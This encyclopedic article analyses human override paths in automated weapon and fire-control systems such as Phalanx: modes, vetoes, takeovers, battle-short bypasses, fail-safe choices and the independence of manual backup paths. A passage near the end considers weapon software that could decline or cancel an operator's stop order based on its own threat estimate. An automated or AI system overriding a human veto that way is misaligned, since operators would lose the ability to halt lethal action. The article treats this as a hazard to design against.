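# Human override paths in automated weapon and fire-control systems, including learned controllers

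## What a fire-control system does and where a person can act on it

A fire-control system is the set of sensors, computers, drives and circuits that finds a target, aims a weapon at it and releases the shot. Warships, tanks, combat aircraft and ground-based air-defence batteries all use them. In the simplest systems, a gunner performs most of these steps and the machine only corrects the aim, while the most automated can go from the first radar echo to the last round without anyone touching a control. Most systems still let a person intervene. An override is any human action that replaces, stops or prevents what the automation would otherwise do.

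A person might step in at several different points, so saying "the operator can override it" means little without specifying which one. These points are easiest to see by following one engagement through a real weapon.

The Phalanx is a useful example because it can do the whole job alone. It is a 20-millimetre Gatling gun on a ship's deck, with its own radars on the same mount, and it shoots down missiles and aircraft that have got past the ship's other defences. The Navy first installed it in 1980, on the USS Coral Sea. The U.S. Navy's public fact file *MK 15* (2021) describes Phalanx as the only deployed close-in weapon that can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess its kills by itself. General Dynamics, which sold the Phalanx business in 1992, makes much the same claim in its brochure *Phalanx Close In Weapon System* (2024). Neither is neutral on whether Phalanx is the only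 such weapon, but nobody disputes that it can do these things.

### One engagement, step by step

The U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2003), a training manual for the sailors who run these systems, divides an engagement into six operations: detection, acquisition and tracking, prediction, positioning of the gun or launcher, guidance (for missiles only) and evaluation. This division suits technicians but doesn't show the decisions a person might override, so the account below treats identification, the choice of target, arming and firing as separate steps.

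The first step is detection, in which a search radar sweeps a wide area and reports echoes. Phalanx has separate search and tracking radars because the narrow beam that tracks a target well would easily miss one while searching. According to the manual, the search radar has a range of about five nautical miles and the tracking radar about one. A person can change what the system searches for or switch the radar off. Some radars also allow manual operation. The manual describes the SPS-48, a long-range air-search radar whose operators can search, detect and track by hand from their consoles.

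Next the system has to track the target it has found. The tracking radar points at the target, measures the gap between where it is pointing and where the target is, and drives its motors to close the gap, repeating this cycle in what engineers call a feedback loop. On Phalanx the loop is automatic, and the current version adds an infrared camera with its own automatic tracker. In the general sequence that the U.S. Navy manual teaches, however, either an operator or a control circuit may keep the radar aligned with the target. A person can therefore take over tracking entirely, given a display, a hand control, and a target slow enough to follow.

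Next, a person or a machine has to identify the target. The manual's example of an imaginary night watch on a cruiser shows how they can divide this work. A receiver picks up a radar emission and compares it with a stored library, and the equipment classifies the source as an attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles. When the aircraft's radar changes from searching to following a single target, the officer on watch concludes, under the rules of engagement, that the aircraft intends to attack. Many ships also carry "identification, friend or foe" equipment, which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer. The Navy's list of Phalanx functions includes threat evaluation but has no separate entry for identification. Threat evaluation is narrower, since a friendly object can still look like a threat.

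At this step a person can correct a target's label, and the correction affects later steps. *An Operational Computer Program to Control Self Defense Surface Missile System Operations* (Roe, 1991) described a program then under development for ships armed with the Seasparrow missile. If a target's identity changed to "friend" after the program had assigned a weapon to it, the program cancelled the assignment.

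When several targets arrive together, a fire-control system has to rank them. The program that Roe described computed a threat factor for each target, based on the time left to engage it given its range, closing speed and heading, with an allowance for its ability to turn. Without heading and turning, the calculation is essentially range divided by closing speed. A missile 9 kilometres away and closing at 300 metres per second leaves 30 seconds. One that is 12 kilometres away and closing at 600 metres per second leaves 20, so it ranks higher even though it is farther away. The program then picked a weapon and the number of missiles to fire. An operator could assign a target directly. But a good deal of human control over an automated weapon happens before any target appears, and here the operator could also set rules in advance, which could differ from one sector around the ship to another.

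The system then computes the aim point, which must be ahead of a moving target because the shell takes time to arrive. If the shell takes one second and the target crosses at 250 metres per second, the gun must lead it by 250 metres. The computer also allows for wind, for the ship's own course and speed, and for its pitch and roll, which gyroscopes measure. Phalanx's radar tracks its outgoing rounds as well as the target, and the computer shifts the aim to bring the two together. People used to make this correction by eye, and sometimes still do. For guns in general, the U.S. Navy manual allows for corrections from a human spotter who watches where the shots fall.

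Electric motors swing the Phalanx mount to the computed angle and keep it there while the ship rolls. A person who controlled such motors directly could point a gun without the fire-control computer. The manual's short account of Phalanx includes commands to fire and to disengage but no mention of pointing the gun by hand.

Arming and firing are separate acts, even where a single button seems to do both. Arming a weapon puts it in a state in which an order to fire will take effect. Interlocks, which block an action until a stated condition holds, guard this stage. A typical one stops a gun from firing while it points at the ship's own structure. Firing is the release itself, and until then a person can undo everything, since a gun that has tracked and aimed at the wrong object has harmed nobody. Afterward a person can only limit the damage, and the Phalanx gun leaves little time for that.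 It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft, and its magazine holds 1,550, enough for about 21 seconds of continuous fire.

Last, the system assesses the result. Phalanx automatically assesses whether it has destroyed the target. An older fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, lists "cease fire" among the weapon's automatic functions, so a person does not normally end the burst. Roe's program gave people a larger role at this step. For a Seasparrow shot, it used the judgement of the operator at the missile system's radar console on whether the missile had succeeded, and it sent surviving targets back for another engagement. A mistaken assessment can lead to a second salvo at a target that is already falling into the sea, or to no second salvo at one that is still approaching.

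All of this happens fast. Roe put a typical self-defence engagement, from detection onwards, at 20 to 70 seconds.

### Modes, and the trouble with the word "manual"

The mode determines which of these steps wait for a person. In automatic mode the system engages unless a person stops it, while in semi-automatic mode it fires only after a person approves, which is called consent.

The Navy's labels for Phalanx don't quite match the definitions above. Its manual gives the gun two primary modes, automatic and manual. In automatic mode the computer program determines which target is a threat, engages it and carries the process through to the kill. In manual mode the computer still identifies the threat, then gives a "recommend fire" indication, and the operator fires. This is semi-automatic by those definitions, because the operator doesn't aim the gun and acts only after the machine has found,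 tracked and evaluated the target. The operator works from a local control panel or from a remote one in the combat information centre, the room that houses the ship's displays and weapon controls, and also has what the Navy calls a manual override, which disengages the gun from a target.

The modes differ most clearly when no command arrives from the operator, because the gun can still fire in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. This holds even if the command is missing because the operator is distracted, the panel is dead or a cable is broken.

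Whether a weapon is automatic often depends on the time and the target, because its mode can change and need not apply to the whole weapon. The Ship Self-Defense System, which connects the sensors and weapons of U.S. warships that lack the larger Aegis system, can show operators a "recommend engage" message or fire the weapons itself, depending on how the crew sets it. Roe's program had automatic, semi-automatic and manual modes for everything from detection to weapon assignment, and it could send one target to a launcher for automatic engagement and another for semi-automatic engagement. The operator could override it in any mode at any time.

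Policy writers describe much the same differences in terms of a loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches three phrases to Pentagon categories. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, an operator can monitor the weapon and halt its engagements. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention after someone activates it.

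Phalanx in its manual mode is hard to classify in these terms. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, uses a five-step scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The human is in the loop at the first two steps, where a person either deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack or chooses from a list that a program suggests. The human is on the loop at the next two, where a program selects the target and either waits for approval or allows a limited time for a veto, an order that stops the engagement. At the fifth step, the program attacks with no human involvement. On this scale, Phalanx waiting for a sailor to press the button counts as on the loop. Under the American wording, the classification depends on whether approving a recommendation amounts to selecting a target, which is arguable either way. In everyday speech,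 a weapon that cannot fire without a person's approval sounds like a clear case of a human in the loop.

None of the three phrases is an agreed legal category. The Congressional Research Service notes that there isn't even an agreed international definition of the lethal autonomous weapons they usually describe. The phrases are useful shorthand, but for engineering purposes it is safer to specify each step and who acts on it, including who selects, who approves, and who can stop it and by what means.

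### Distance is a separate matter

Remote operation is different from automation, though people often confuse the two. In remote operation, a person aims or fires over a link, from another room or another continent, while in automation the machine does some of the person's work. A system can have either one without the other.

A weapon can be operated remotely, automated, or both, and Bode and Watts give examples of the first two. The MQ-9 Reaper drone flies far from its crew, but Bode and Watts class it as remote-controlled, with people in manual control of its targeting functions. With the Mark 14 gunsight of the Second World War, the gunner stood at the gun and kept the enemy aircraft in his crosshairs by hand, while the sight automatically corrected for the distance the aircraft would travel before the shells arrived. Phalanx is both remote and automated, since its operator can sit at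 a panel deep inside the ship while the computer runs the gun.

Remote operation and automation create different problems for overrides. A remote operator with no automation loses all control of the weapon when the link fails. A gunner standing beside an automated mount doesn't need a link, but may have no control that works when the computer fails. Moving the operator closer to the weapon can remove the dependence on the link, but not the dependence on the computer.

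### What a learned component is

Everything described so far could run on rules that engineers wrote, such as ranking threats by time remaining, and anyone with the program can check those rules. A learned component gets its behaviour from training. Engineers choose a mathematical structure with many adjustable values and run it on examples or in a simulator, while a training procedure changes the values a little at a time until the outputs score well. The trained component may do the job better than the written rule, but it contains no line of code that a person could point to as the reason one missile ranked above another.

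Such a component can be used in several of the steps above. In recognition, it labels a camera image or radar return, for example as "helicopter". In tracking, it follows one object through clutter. In aiming, it turns the track into motor commands, replacing the written ballistic calculations or the feedback loop. In weapon assignment, it matches the available weapons to the full set of targets. One system may have a learned recogniser and written rules for everything else, so the term "AI weapon", like "automatic weapon", leaves unclear which steps it describes.

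The weapon selection program that Roe described in 1991 followed embedded rules, and its developers were already considering using artificial intelligence to adapt some of those rules to changing conditions. Thirty years later, Bode and Watts still listed machine learning in air defence under potential future systems. A learned controller may finish training before the weapon enters service or continue learning afterwards. If it continues, operators end up supervising a system that differs somewhat from the one they trained on. U.S. policy requires the system to be tested again when learning changes how it operates.

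It matters to the operator which part of the system is learned. Suppose a learned component identifies targets and the weapon needs the operator's consent to fire. If the screen shows only the component's label for the target, the operator has to rely on that label, and the human check adds little. If the screen also shows the raw camera image, the operator can check the label against it. Even if the component seldom fails, there is still the question of what the operator can do when it does.

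Much of what operators call override also runs through the automation. The operator in Roe's account could order "hold-fire" or "break-engage" (stop engaging a target), and these orders acted within the same program that ranked the threats and assigned the weapons. Each missile system the program directed also had a firing officer, further down the chain, who was responsible for the actual engagement. The operator's orders work only as well as the program that carries them out. A person further down the chain may be able to stop the shot even when the program is wrong or has frozen, provided that their control does not depend on the program. Designers can build such a control for a single step, such as the firing circuit, or for several, so that a person could also track a target and point the gun. Each control has drawbacks, and some are of little use at the speed of a missile, so designers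 have to decide which steps a person should be able to reach without going through the automation.

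## The kinds of override: veto, takeover, deactivation and bypass

A person can override an automated weapon by stopping an engagement, taking over its work, switching it off, or bypassing a part that is blocking them.

A veto is an order that stops an engagement the system would otherwise carry out. "Hold-fire" and "break-engage" in Roe's program are vetoes, and so is the command that disengages Phalanx from a target. In a takeover, a person aims or fires the weapon in place of the automation. A takeover can be partial, for example when an operator steers the tracking radar by hand and leaves the ballistic calculation to the computer. Deactivation means switching off a function or the whole system, so that it starts no further engagement. A bypass routes around a failed component or a safety interlock, such as a spare firing circuit that works when the main one has failed.

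Engineering documents do not always use the word "override" consistently. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), written for the managers and engineers who develop military robots, defines an override as "the forced bypassing of prerequisite checks" on something the operator has ordered. In the terms above, that covers only a bypass. But the guide also recommends an "override capability to abort" a robot's autonomous actions, which is a veto. A requirement that a weapon "have an override" could therefore mean either a way to remove a protection or a way to stop the weapon.

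### Telling a veto from consent

A weapon in semi-automatic mode fires only with the operator's consent. Withholding consent isn't an override, because the weapon wouldn't have fired without it. If a weapon fires when no command arrives, the operator has only a veto, even if the system has a button marked "approve" and waits for a countdown to run out before firing.

Read literally, this definition of consent could include switching a gun to automatic mode, since the gun wouldn't fire automatically otherwise. The Department of Defense describes a Navy weapons system with a mode called AUTO-SPECIAL, in which the system acquires air contacts, decides which are threats, assigns weapons and manages the engagement until the target is gone, all without human input. Whoever selects that mode has approved a kind of behaviour, possibly hours before any target appears. Consent here therefore means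 approval of a particular engagement after the system has found the target.

A rule can require several commands before a weapon fires without requiring a human to give any of them. The Department of Defense guide calls for at least two independent messages, one to arm and one to fire, in the right order and each from a separate action by an "authorized entity". But it defines that term to include a machine with decision-making authority, so two computers, at least one of them outside the robot, could satisfy the rule with nobody watching. The Department of Energy's *Safety Functions and Other Features of Remotely Operated Weapon Systems (ROWS)* (2008), a voluntary standard for remotely operated guns and similar weapons at the department's sites, rules out any firing without a command from a human operator.

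An operator's consent to fire can also become outdated. The Department of Defense gives the example of an armed drone that loses its radio link before it can carry out an order to fire, and turns for home as its lost-link instructions require. If the link returns, the drone might then carry out the order, even though the target may have moved or surrendered. The guide's remedy is to limit how long an undelivered message stays valid, and the Department of Energy similarly suggests cancelling commands that arrive too late. Without such a limit, the operator may have to veto a shot that is no longer wanted.

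| Kind | What the person does | Whether it stops or causes fire | Where in the engagement it acts | What state it leaves the weapon in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent (not an override) | Approves one engagement | Permits fire | After the system has selected a target, before it fires | Free to fire at that target only |
| Veto | Orders the system to drop an engagement | Stops fire | From target selection to firing, or later if the weapon can take orders in flight | Still on, and able to engage other targets |
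| Takeover | Aims or fires in place of the automation | Can do either | At any step with a manual control, such as tracking, aiming or firing | In the person's hands until they give it back |
| Deactivation | Switches off a function or the whole system | Prevents later fire, but may not stop an engagement already under way | Before the next engagement starts | Off, or with less automation, until somebody restores it |
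| Bypass | Routes around a failed part or an interlock | Stops nothing, and can make fire possible where something had blocked it | At whichever step the part or interlock affects | Working, but on a backup or with less protection |

Handing back control of the weapon after a takeover carries its own risk. The Department of Energy requires the weapon's safeties to engage automatically when an operator gives up control or when control passes from one station to another. The mount may keep turning in response to its sensors, but it can't fire until an operator releases the safeties again.

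### Stopping fire, causing fire, and "fail safe"

A veto or a deactivation can only stop a weapon from firing, so if someone presses the button by mistake, or a fault produces the same signal, the weapon stops firing. A takeover or a bypass of a firing interlock can also make the weapon fire, so building in either one adds a way for it to fire when it shouldn't. Designers therefore try to make the weapon easy to stop and hard to fire. In one Department of Defense example, the operator of a robot with machine guns has to take three independent actions to fire them. In another, a single kill switch stops the firing immediately.

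The Department of Energy requires three separate commands, to enable, arm and fire, so that no single action or event can cause inadvertent firing. It claims that this brings the chance of simultaneous failure below one in a million. That figure is correct if each command has less than a one in a hundred chance of occurring falsely and the three are independent, since 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001.

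If any one of three buttons can stop the gun, only one has to work, but each button adds a chance of a false stop. If each has an independent 1% chance of causing one, the total chance is 1 − 0.99³, or nearly 3%. That risk is acceptable on a test range, where a false stop may waste only an afternoon, and the Department of Defense suggests that designers consider giving several operators there the ability to cease fire. The risk is more serious on a ship under attack, because a false stop could lead to the loss of the ship.

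This is why "fail safe" is ambiguous. The Department of Defense guide defines a fail-safe system as one that reverts, after any malfunction affecting safety, to a state with a known and acceptable risk. Which state that is depends on the situation and on whose risk is counted. In the guide's example, "weapons armed" is unsafe during logistics but safe when engaging a target, "except to the enemy". The Department of Energy standard is stricter. Its safe configuration always means that the safeties are on, and a gun must default to it when power or communication fails. A site with its own armed guards can probably manage for a while with a gun that can't fire, but the standard recommends backup power for critical guns, which implies that losing one still carries some risk.

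A ship with a missile 30 seconds away has much less room to hold fire. Suppose that firing always destroys the contact, that holding fire always lets it through, and that losing the ship would be ten times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. If p is the probability that the contact is hostile, and shooting down a friendly aircraft counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 1 − p from firing and 10p from holding fire. Holding fire is better only while 10p is less than 1 − p, which means while p is below 1/11, or about 9%. These assumptions are crude, but changing them would move the threshold without removing it. The probability that an unidentified contact is hostile is usually far below 9% in peacetime but may be far above it in the middle of a missile raid, so a default of holding fire that is right in peacetime could be disastrous during a raid.

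Engineers have a separate term, "fail-operational", for a design that keeps working despite a malfunction. Neither label gives the crew enough information, so a specification is clearer if it states the behaviour, for example whether the system holds fire or stays in automatic mode if the operator's panel loses power.

### An emergency stop and a brief intervention

An emergency stop combines a veto with a deactivation. The Department of Defense defines it as the operation of a circuit that overrides the controls, removes drive power and stops all moving parts without creating additional hazards. The Department of Energy requires an emergency stop on every system that meets its standard. The stop must disable the mount and prevent the firing sequence, and someone must reset it by hand afterwards.

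A gentler option is to pause the automation briefly. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, calls this an intervention and argues that designers should deliberately provide for it. He mentions weapons only in passing, and his examples are cars, warehouses and smart homes. A driver might pause a self-parking car until small children have walked past. The system stays active in the background, and either the person or the system can end the pause, so no restart is needed.

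Herrmann argues against relying on the emergency stop because pressing it can cause a costly interruption and a slow restart, so people tend to avoid it. Instead, they let a process run despite their doubts or find an unofficial way around the problem. In one of his examples, cars joining a motorway can needlessly trigger a truck's automatic brakes, so some drivers switch the system off and occasionally forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended automatic braking for a set time would prevent the needless braking, and drivers wouldn't have to remember to turn the system back on.

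Herrmann argues this without measuring how often people hesitate over a stop button, and he acknowledges that his wider scheme, which ranks interventions by mental effort, comes from theory rather than his own empirical work. Still, the reasoning seems even stronger for weapons than for trucks. Suppose three contacts are approaching a ship and the operator doubts one of them. If the only control is a stop that takes a minute to reset, pressing it could leave the ship without that weapon for most of an engagement, which Roe estimates at 20 to 70 seconds. The operator then has a good reason not to press it, even when the doubt is justified. Vetoing one target keeps the weapon available for the other two, so the operator can do it on weaker evidence.

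Automatic resumption is less suitable for weapons than for trucks. When a truck's automatic braking comes back on after a pause, the worst it is likely to do is brake for no reason, whereas an automatic gun can shoot someone. The timer that protects a forgetful driver could return a gun to automatic mode while the operator is still on the radio trying to identify a friendly helicopter overhead. The Department of Energy's manual reset prevents this, and so does its rule that a gun stays in its safe configuration when power returns.

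One compromise would be to let detection and tracking resume automatically but keep automatic firing off until a person restored it. The restart would be quick, so the operator would lose little by stopping the weapon. However, if the crew forgot to restore automatic firing, the weapon would track an incoming missile without firing at it, so the display would have to make it very obvious that automatic firing was off.

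### Battle short

A battle short is a switch that keeps equipment running in combat by overriding protective interlocks that would otherwise shut it down. It does roughly the opposite of an emergency stop, and in the classification above it is a bypass.

*Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a passage from a training text for electronics technicians, describes the battle short switch on a computer. Normally an interlock cuts the power if the computer gets too hot because a part has failed or the cooling is inadequate. With battle short on, the computer keeps its power despite the heat. This is usually needed only in battle. Some computers also have a horn to warn that they are overheating.

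The switch is meant to keep the computer working, even if heat damages it. If the computer runs a fire-control system, the ship may keep its weapon working for the few minutes it is needed. But the fault that caused the heat remains, so the computer may suffer permanent damage or still fail during the engagement. It might also keep running but make errors, which could be worse than a shutdown in a fire-control system, because a crew can see a dead screen more easily than a slightly wrong aim point.

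The case for battle short depends on what the interlock protects. It is strongest when the interlock protects only equipment, since losing a computer is minor compared with losing a ship. It is much weaker for an interlock that keeps people away from high voltage or a moving gun, and weaker still for one that stops a gun from firing into its own ship, because bypassing these would endanger the people the weapon is supposed to defend. A single switch that suspended every interlock at once would be hard to justify.

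The Department of Defense classes any forced bypassing of checks as a hazardous operation that requires strict procedural controls. Its guide also repeats the order of preference in MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's system-safety standard, which is that designers should eliminate the hazard if they can, then add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on procedures and training last. Battle short removes a safety device, so the crew must rely on a warning horn, if there is one, and their training, the two weakest protections on the list. The Department of Energy requires electrical interlocks that prevent its guns from firing unless the guns are operationally deployed, and its standard contains no battle-short exception.

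The Department of Defense's definition of battle short doesn't specify what rank may authorise it, though the guide generally restricts operation to authorised and trained people who follow authorised procedures. The decision trades damage to a machine against danger to the whole ship, so it makes sense for the commanding officer to make it, since a technician beside the hot cabinet knows much less about the battle, despite knowing more about the computer. The commanding officer would probably have to set the conditions beforehand, because an overheating alarm in the middle of an attack leaves little time to ask. Somebody also has to switch battle short off afterwards, and a tired crew could forget to, just as Herrmann's truck drivers forget their brakes.

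### Some hard cases

An operator cannot stop a missile in flight if it has no abort link, a channel through which it can receive an order to break off. The Department of Defense guide defines "cease-fire" for air-defence units as an order to stop firing but keep tracking, with missiles already in flight continuing to their targets. A crew can therefore obey a cease-fire and still destroy an aircraft several seconds later.

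An order sent over an abort link for a missile to self-destruct or turn away is a veto, because the engagement would otherwise have gone ahead. It is worse than a veto before launch because the missile is lost, falling debris can be a hazard, and the order works only while the link does. Designers must also decide in advance whether a missile that loses its link continues or aborts, which raises the fail-safe problem again.

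Suppose two launchers are engaging the same aircraft and a hold-fire order reaches only one of them. The order acts as a veto on that launcher but has no effect on the other, so the aircraft is still in danger. Under the Department of Defense guide, an operator has "positive control" only if a valid command is sent, received and acknowledged, the system verifies it, authenticates the sender and carries it out, and the operator is notified that this has happened. The operator here doesn't have positive control of the second launcher. If the display shows "holding fire" as soon as the order is sent, the operator can't tell from it that the order failed to reach one launcher. For this reason, the guide recommends showing a system's actual status alongside the status the operator commanded.

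An operator might also change mode without cancelling anything. Suppose an operator sees something odd and switches a gun from automatic to semi-automatic while it is engaging a target. The switch deactivates automatic firing for later targets. If the mode governs only new engagements, however, the gun will finish the current one, and the operator has deactivated a function without vetoing anything. This is easy to miss because the operator knows which mode the gun is in but misunderstands what the mode covers. The Department of Defense guide similarly warns that a system that goes from training mode to operational mode without clearing its memory could keep invalid tracks in the weapon control system. A mode switch should either cancel every engagement under way or show the operator which ones will continue, and it should do the same thing each time. The Department of Energy already forbids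 any single switch on its guns from performing different actions in different situations.

The hardest case is a request to stop that the software may decline. Some refusals are compatible with a veto. A false cease-fire order would be very useful to an attacker, so a weapon should check who is giving the order. Some steps may also be unsafe to interrupt, and the Department of Defense asks each development programme to identify which functions an operator can abort. In both situations, an authorised operator can know beforehand when the order will work.

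An operator's veto becomes only a request if the software weighs it against its own estimate of the threat. The Department of Defense guide says that a robot should challenge commands that violate safety protocol. This is sensible for a command to fire but could cause trouble if a programmer applied it to a command to stop. Herrmann likewise suggests that a system might end a human intervention that could lead to danger. On an automatic gun, the software could judge holding fire to be dangerous, so such a feature would let it cancel the operator's veto.

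## When a manual path is independent, and what it adds to reliability

A manual path matters most after the automation has failed, so it has to survive whatever caused the failure. Two paths are independent if they share no sensor, power supply, processor, software, data link or display whose failure would disable both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or event disables two paths meant to back each other up. This can happen even without a shared part, as when a fire in a cable duct cuts two separate cables.

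Whether a manual control can safely share a component with the automation depends on what the control is for. A shared power supply does no harm if the control exists to stop the gun and the gun can't fire without power. But if the control exists so that a sailor can aim and fire after the automation has failed, losing the supply disables both. Some sharing is unavoidable because both paths end at the same gun, and a jam prevents firing by either one.

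The U.S. Army board that reviews fuzes, the devices that set off a munition's explosive, uses a stricter test for the safety features inside them. Janow's *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board* explains that two features are independent only if the failure or subversion of one leaves the other working, and that they must also sense different things. The board would not normally accept two separate locks that both respond to the shock of launch, and it doesn't count velocity and acceleration as different. By that standard, a manual sight that shows the same radar picture as the automation is not an independent check, even if engineers have carefully separated the wiring.

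### Manual and non-learned controls can still be dependent

A joystick control is manual but dependent if the fire-control computer reads the joystick and drives the motors. The gun may turn left whenever the operator pushes left, but if the computer freezes, the joystick stops working along with the automation. This is true even if the control is non-learned and engineers wrote every line of code between the joystick and the motors, because that code runs on the same processor.

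An operator can have a manual control that works without the computer and still depend on the computer for information. Suppose a firing button is wired straight to the gun, but the screen shows only a classifier's labels. If the classifier labels an airliner as a hostile aircraft, the operator may shoot it down, because the direct wiring makes firing more reliable but does not help the operator detect the wrong label.

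Janow's guidance for fuzes suggests a partial remedy. The board lets raw sensor data pass through a missile's guidance computer on its way to the fuze, as long as the computer doesn't modify the data. A fire-control computer could likewise pass a raw camera image to the operator, but the operator would lose the image if the computer stopped. An operator who must keep identifying targets after a computer failure needs a separate camera and screen, or a window.

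| Arrangement | Manual? | Non-learned? | Independent of the automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick read by the fire-control computer | Yes | Yes, if only written code handles it | No, because a computer failure stops both |
| Direct firing button, with a screen showing only a classifier's labels | Yes | The circuit is, but the operator's information isn't | For firing, but not for deciding whether to fire |
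| Backup program of written rules on its own processor, using the same radar | No | Yes | No, because a radar failure stops both |
| Separately powered motor control and firing circuit, with an optical sight | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from faults in the gun itself |

Even the last arrangement usually needs a selector that determines whether the person or the automation drives the motors. Both paths run through the selector, so if it sticks in the automatic position, the operator can't use the manual controls even though they work. Designers can't always remove a shared part, but they can make it simple and give the operator a mechanical way to move it.

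### How the Pentagon grades software by what can intervene

The Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) uses a similar idea to decide how much scrutiny software needs. It normally rates a hazard by combining its severity with its probability. For software, it replaces probability with five software control categories, on the grounds that the chance of a single software function failing is hard to determine and can't come from historical data. The categories depend on how much control the software has and whether anything else can step in before harm occurs.

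| Category | What the software does | What engineers must analyse if a mishap could kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no possibility of planned, safe detection and intervention | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
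| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a "control entity" must complete, with redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | Requirements, architecture and design |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding a mishap doesn't depend on the operator acting | Requirements and architecture |
| 5. No safety impact | Controls nothing hazardous and supplies no safety information | Nothing further |

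Categories 1 to 4 also require in-depth safety testing when a mishap could kill.

The same gun could fall into different categories in different modes. In automatic mode with a human veto, its software is semi-autonomous if there is time to detect a mistake and stop it, and autonomous if there isn't, even if the gun has a stop button. In semi-automatic mode a person completes the command, which meets part of the description of category 3. But that category also assumes redundant sources of safety information, so the operator's consent wouldn't be enough if the classifier's labels were their only source.

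The last column of the table shows that where a mishap could kill, the required analysis is the same for categories 1 and 2, so adding a way to intervene doesn't reduce the work. The requirement to analyse the code drops only at category 3, once there are redundant, independent safeguards. For less severe mishaps that could still cause a permanent partial disability, it drops at category 2. This seems a sensible way to treat guns, since a person's ability to intervene is a weak reason to examine deadly software less closely.

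MIL-STD-882E has changed little since 2012. The Pentagon issued Change 1 on 27 September 2023, mainly to add the protection of civilians (Hales 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). The plan behind it called for safety reviews to cover features such as aborting a weapon after launch. Hales's list of amendments doesn't mention the software categories. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a technical group later identified 62 gaps in the standard, but they treat a successor, MIL-STD-882F, as only a possible next step. No successor appears to be in force, and a Department of the Air Force safety supplement dated 1 May 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, still cites MIL-STD-882E.

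### A gun control with no embedded software

Designers can also take software out of the firing path, as the U.S. Navy did with the M197, a 20-millimetre gun for its MH-60S helicopter. The gun can fire up to 1,500 rounds a minute and began its first operational deployment in April 2013, according to Rotor Review's *Fall 2013 #122* (2013). A pilot fires it with a trigger, so it is not an example of a person overriding an automated weapon, but it does show that a modern gun's firing path can work without a conventional computer.

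Reed's *M197 Weapon Command/Control System MH-60S*, a set of slides from the Navy's weapons centre at Crane, Indiana, lists "no microcontroller or embedded software" among the design objectives. The team also wanted to isolate the gun from the aircraft's systems, except for power, safety interlocks and the weapon triggers, and to make it as safe as possible despite electrical interference, mechanical failure and human error. Other objectives were that it be light, cheap, reliable and quick to develop.

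Reed gives no separate reason for excluding software, but the team did write one down, since Burkart (2011), in *Rapid Integration of the M197 onto the MH-60S*, lists a "Hardware vs. Firmware Justification White Paper" among the project's design studies (firmware is software stored permanently in a device). The project's other objectives suggest what the argument may have been. Hughes (2011), in *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices*, which covers the electronics in munitions' safety features, explains that complex devices need more analysis, documentation and testing, and closer scrutiny from the safety authority. Janow similarly advises fuze designers to limit safety-critical software, and calls certifying the logic in a guidance system expensive and cumbersome. A team short of time and money that had to satisfy safety reviewers could reasonably have left software out for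 all of these reasons.

The design has a control panel in the cockpit and a control unit for the gun. The panel uses paired field-programmable gate arrays for its safety-critical operations. Engineers configure the circuits of these chips for one job instead of programming a general processor. Both chips track whether the weapon is safe or armed. If their results differ, the panel registers a fault, which prevents arming. The panel also prevents arming if an interlock is missing or if it detects a wiring error.

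A circuit called the continuity loop connects the parts of the system, and any part can report a fault by breaking it. A severed wire also breaks the loop, so the loop can signal damage even when the damaged component can't send a message. The control unit checks that commands arrive in the correct sequence and makes the weapon safe if they don't.

The trigger also helps distinguish a pilot's command from a wiring fault. *Rotor Review* describes a two-stage trigger that activates an aiming laser and fires the cannon. The panel treats a gun signal without a laser signal as a fault. A pilot's pull should produce both signals, while a single damaged wire might produce only one.

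Hardware that runs no software can still contain design errors. If both chips in a pair have the same faulty logic, they will produce the same wrong output, and comparing them won't reveal the error. When all of a munition's safety features rely on logic chips, the rules that Hughes describes therefore require at least two of the features to use dissimilar devices. Where practical, at least one feature should use discrete components, which are separate parts such as relays and transistors. The Department of Defense's *Technical Manual for the Use of Logic Devices in Safety Features* (2012) kept these requirements unchanged.

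The M197 is also only partly independent of its helicopter. The gun should still work if the aircraft's other computers crash, but it would not work if the aircraft lost electrical power. Most of the protections Reed describes keep the gun from arming or firing. They make an accidental shot less likely, but each one adds a way for a working gun to be unavailable when the crew needs it.

### What a second path adds

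An independent manual path can prevent most failures even if it is fairly unreliable itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the automation fails on 2% of demands (occasions when the weapon has to engage) and that the manual path meant to take over fails on 10%. Over 10,000 demands, the automation fails 200 times. If the paths are independent, the manual path also fails on 10% of those occasions, so both fail 20 times. That is 0.2% of demands, and 90% fewer failures than with the automation alone.

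Now suppose that a tenth of the automation's failures also disable the manual path, perhaps because both use the same power supply. Of the 200 failures, 20 take out both paths immediately. The manual path is still available for the other 180 and fails on 18 of them. Both therefore fail 38 times in 10,000:

(0.1 × 0.02) + (0.9 × 0.02 × 0.10) = 0.0038, or 0.38%

A modest amount of sharing has nearly doubled the failures, most of which better training can't prevent. If the operator never made a mistake and the manual equipment never failed by itself, the 20 shared failures would remain, for a rate of 0.2%. The rate was the same when the manual path was fully independent but failed one time in ten. On these numbers, removing the shared parts lowers the failure rate as much as making the operator and the manual equipment perfect. At the other extreme, if every failure of the automation also disables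 the manual path, the rate is 2% and the joystick adds nothing to reliability.

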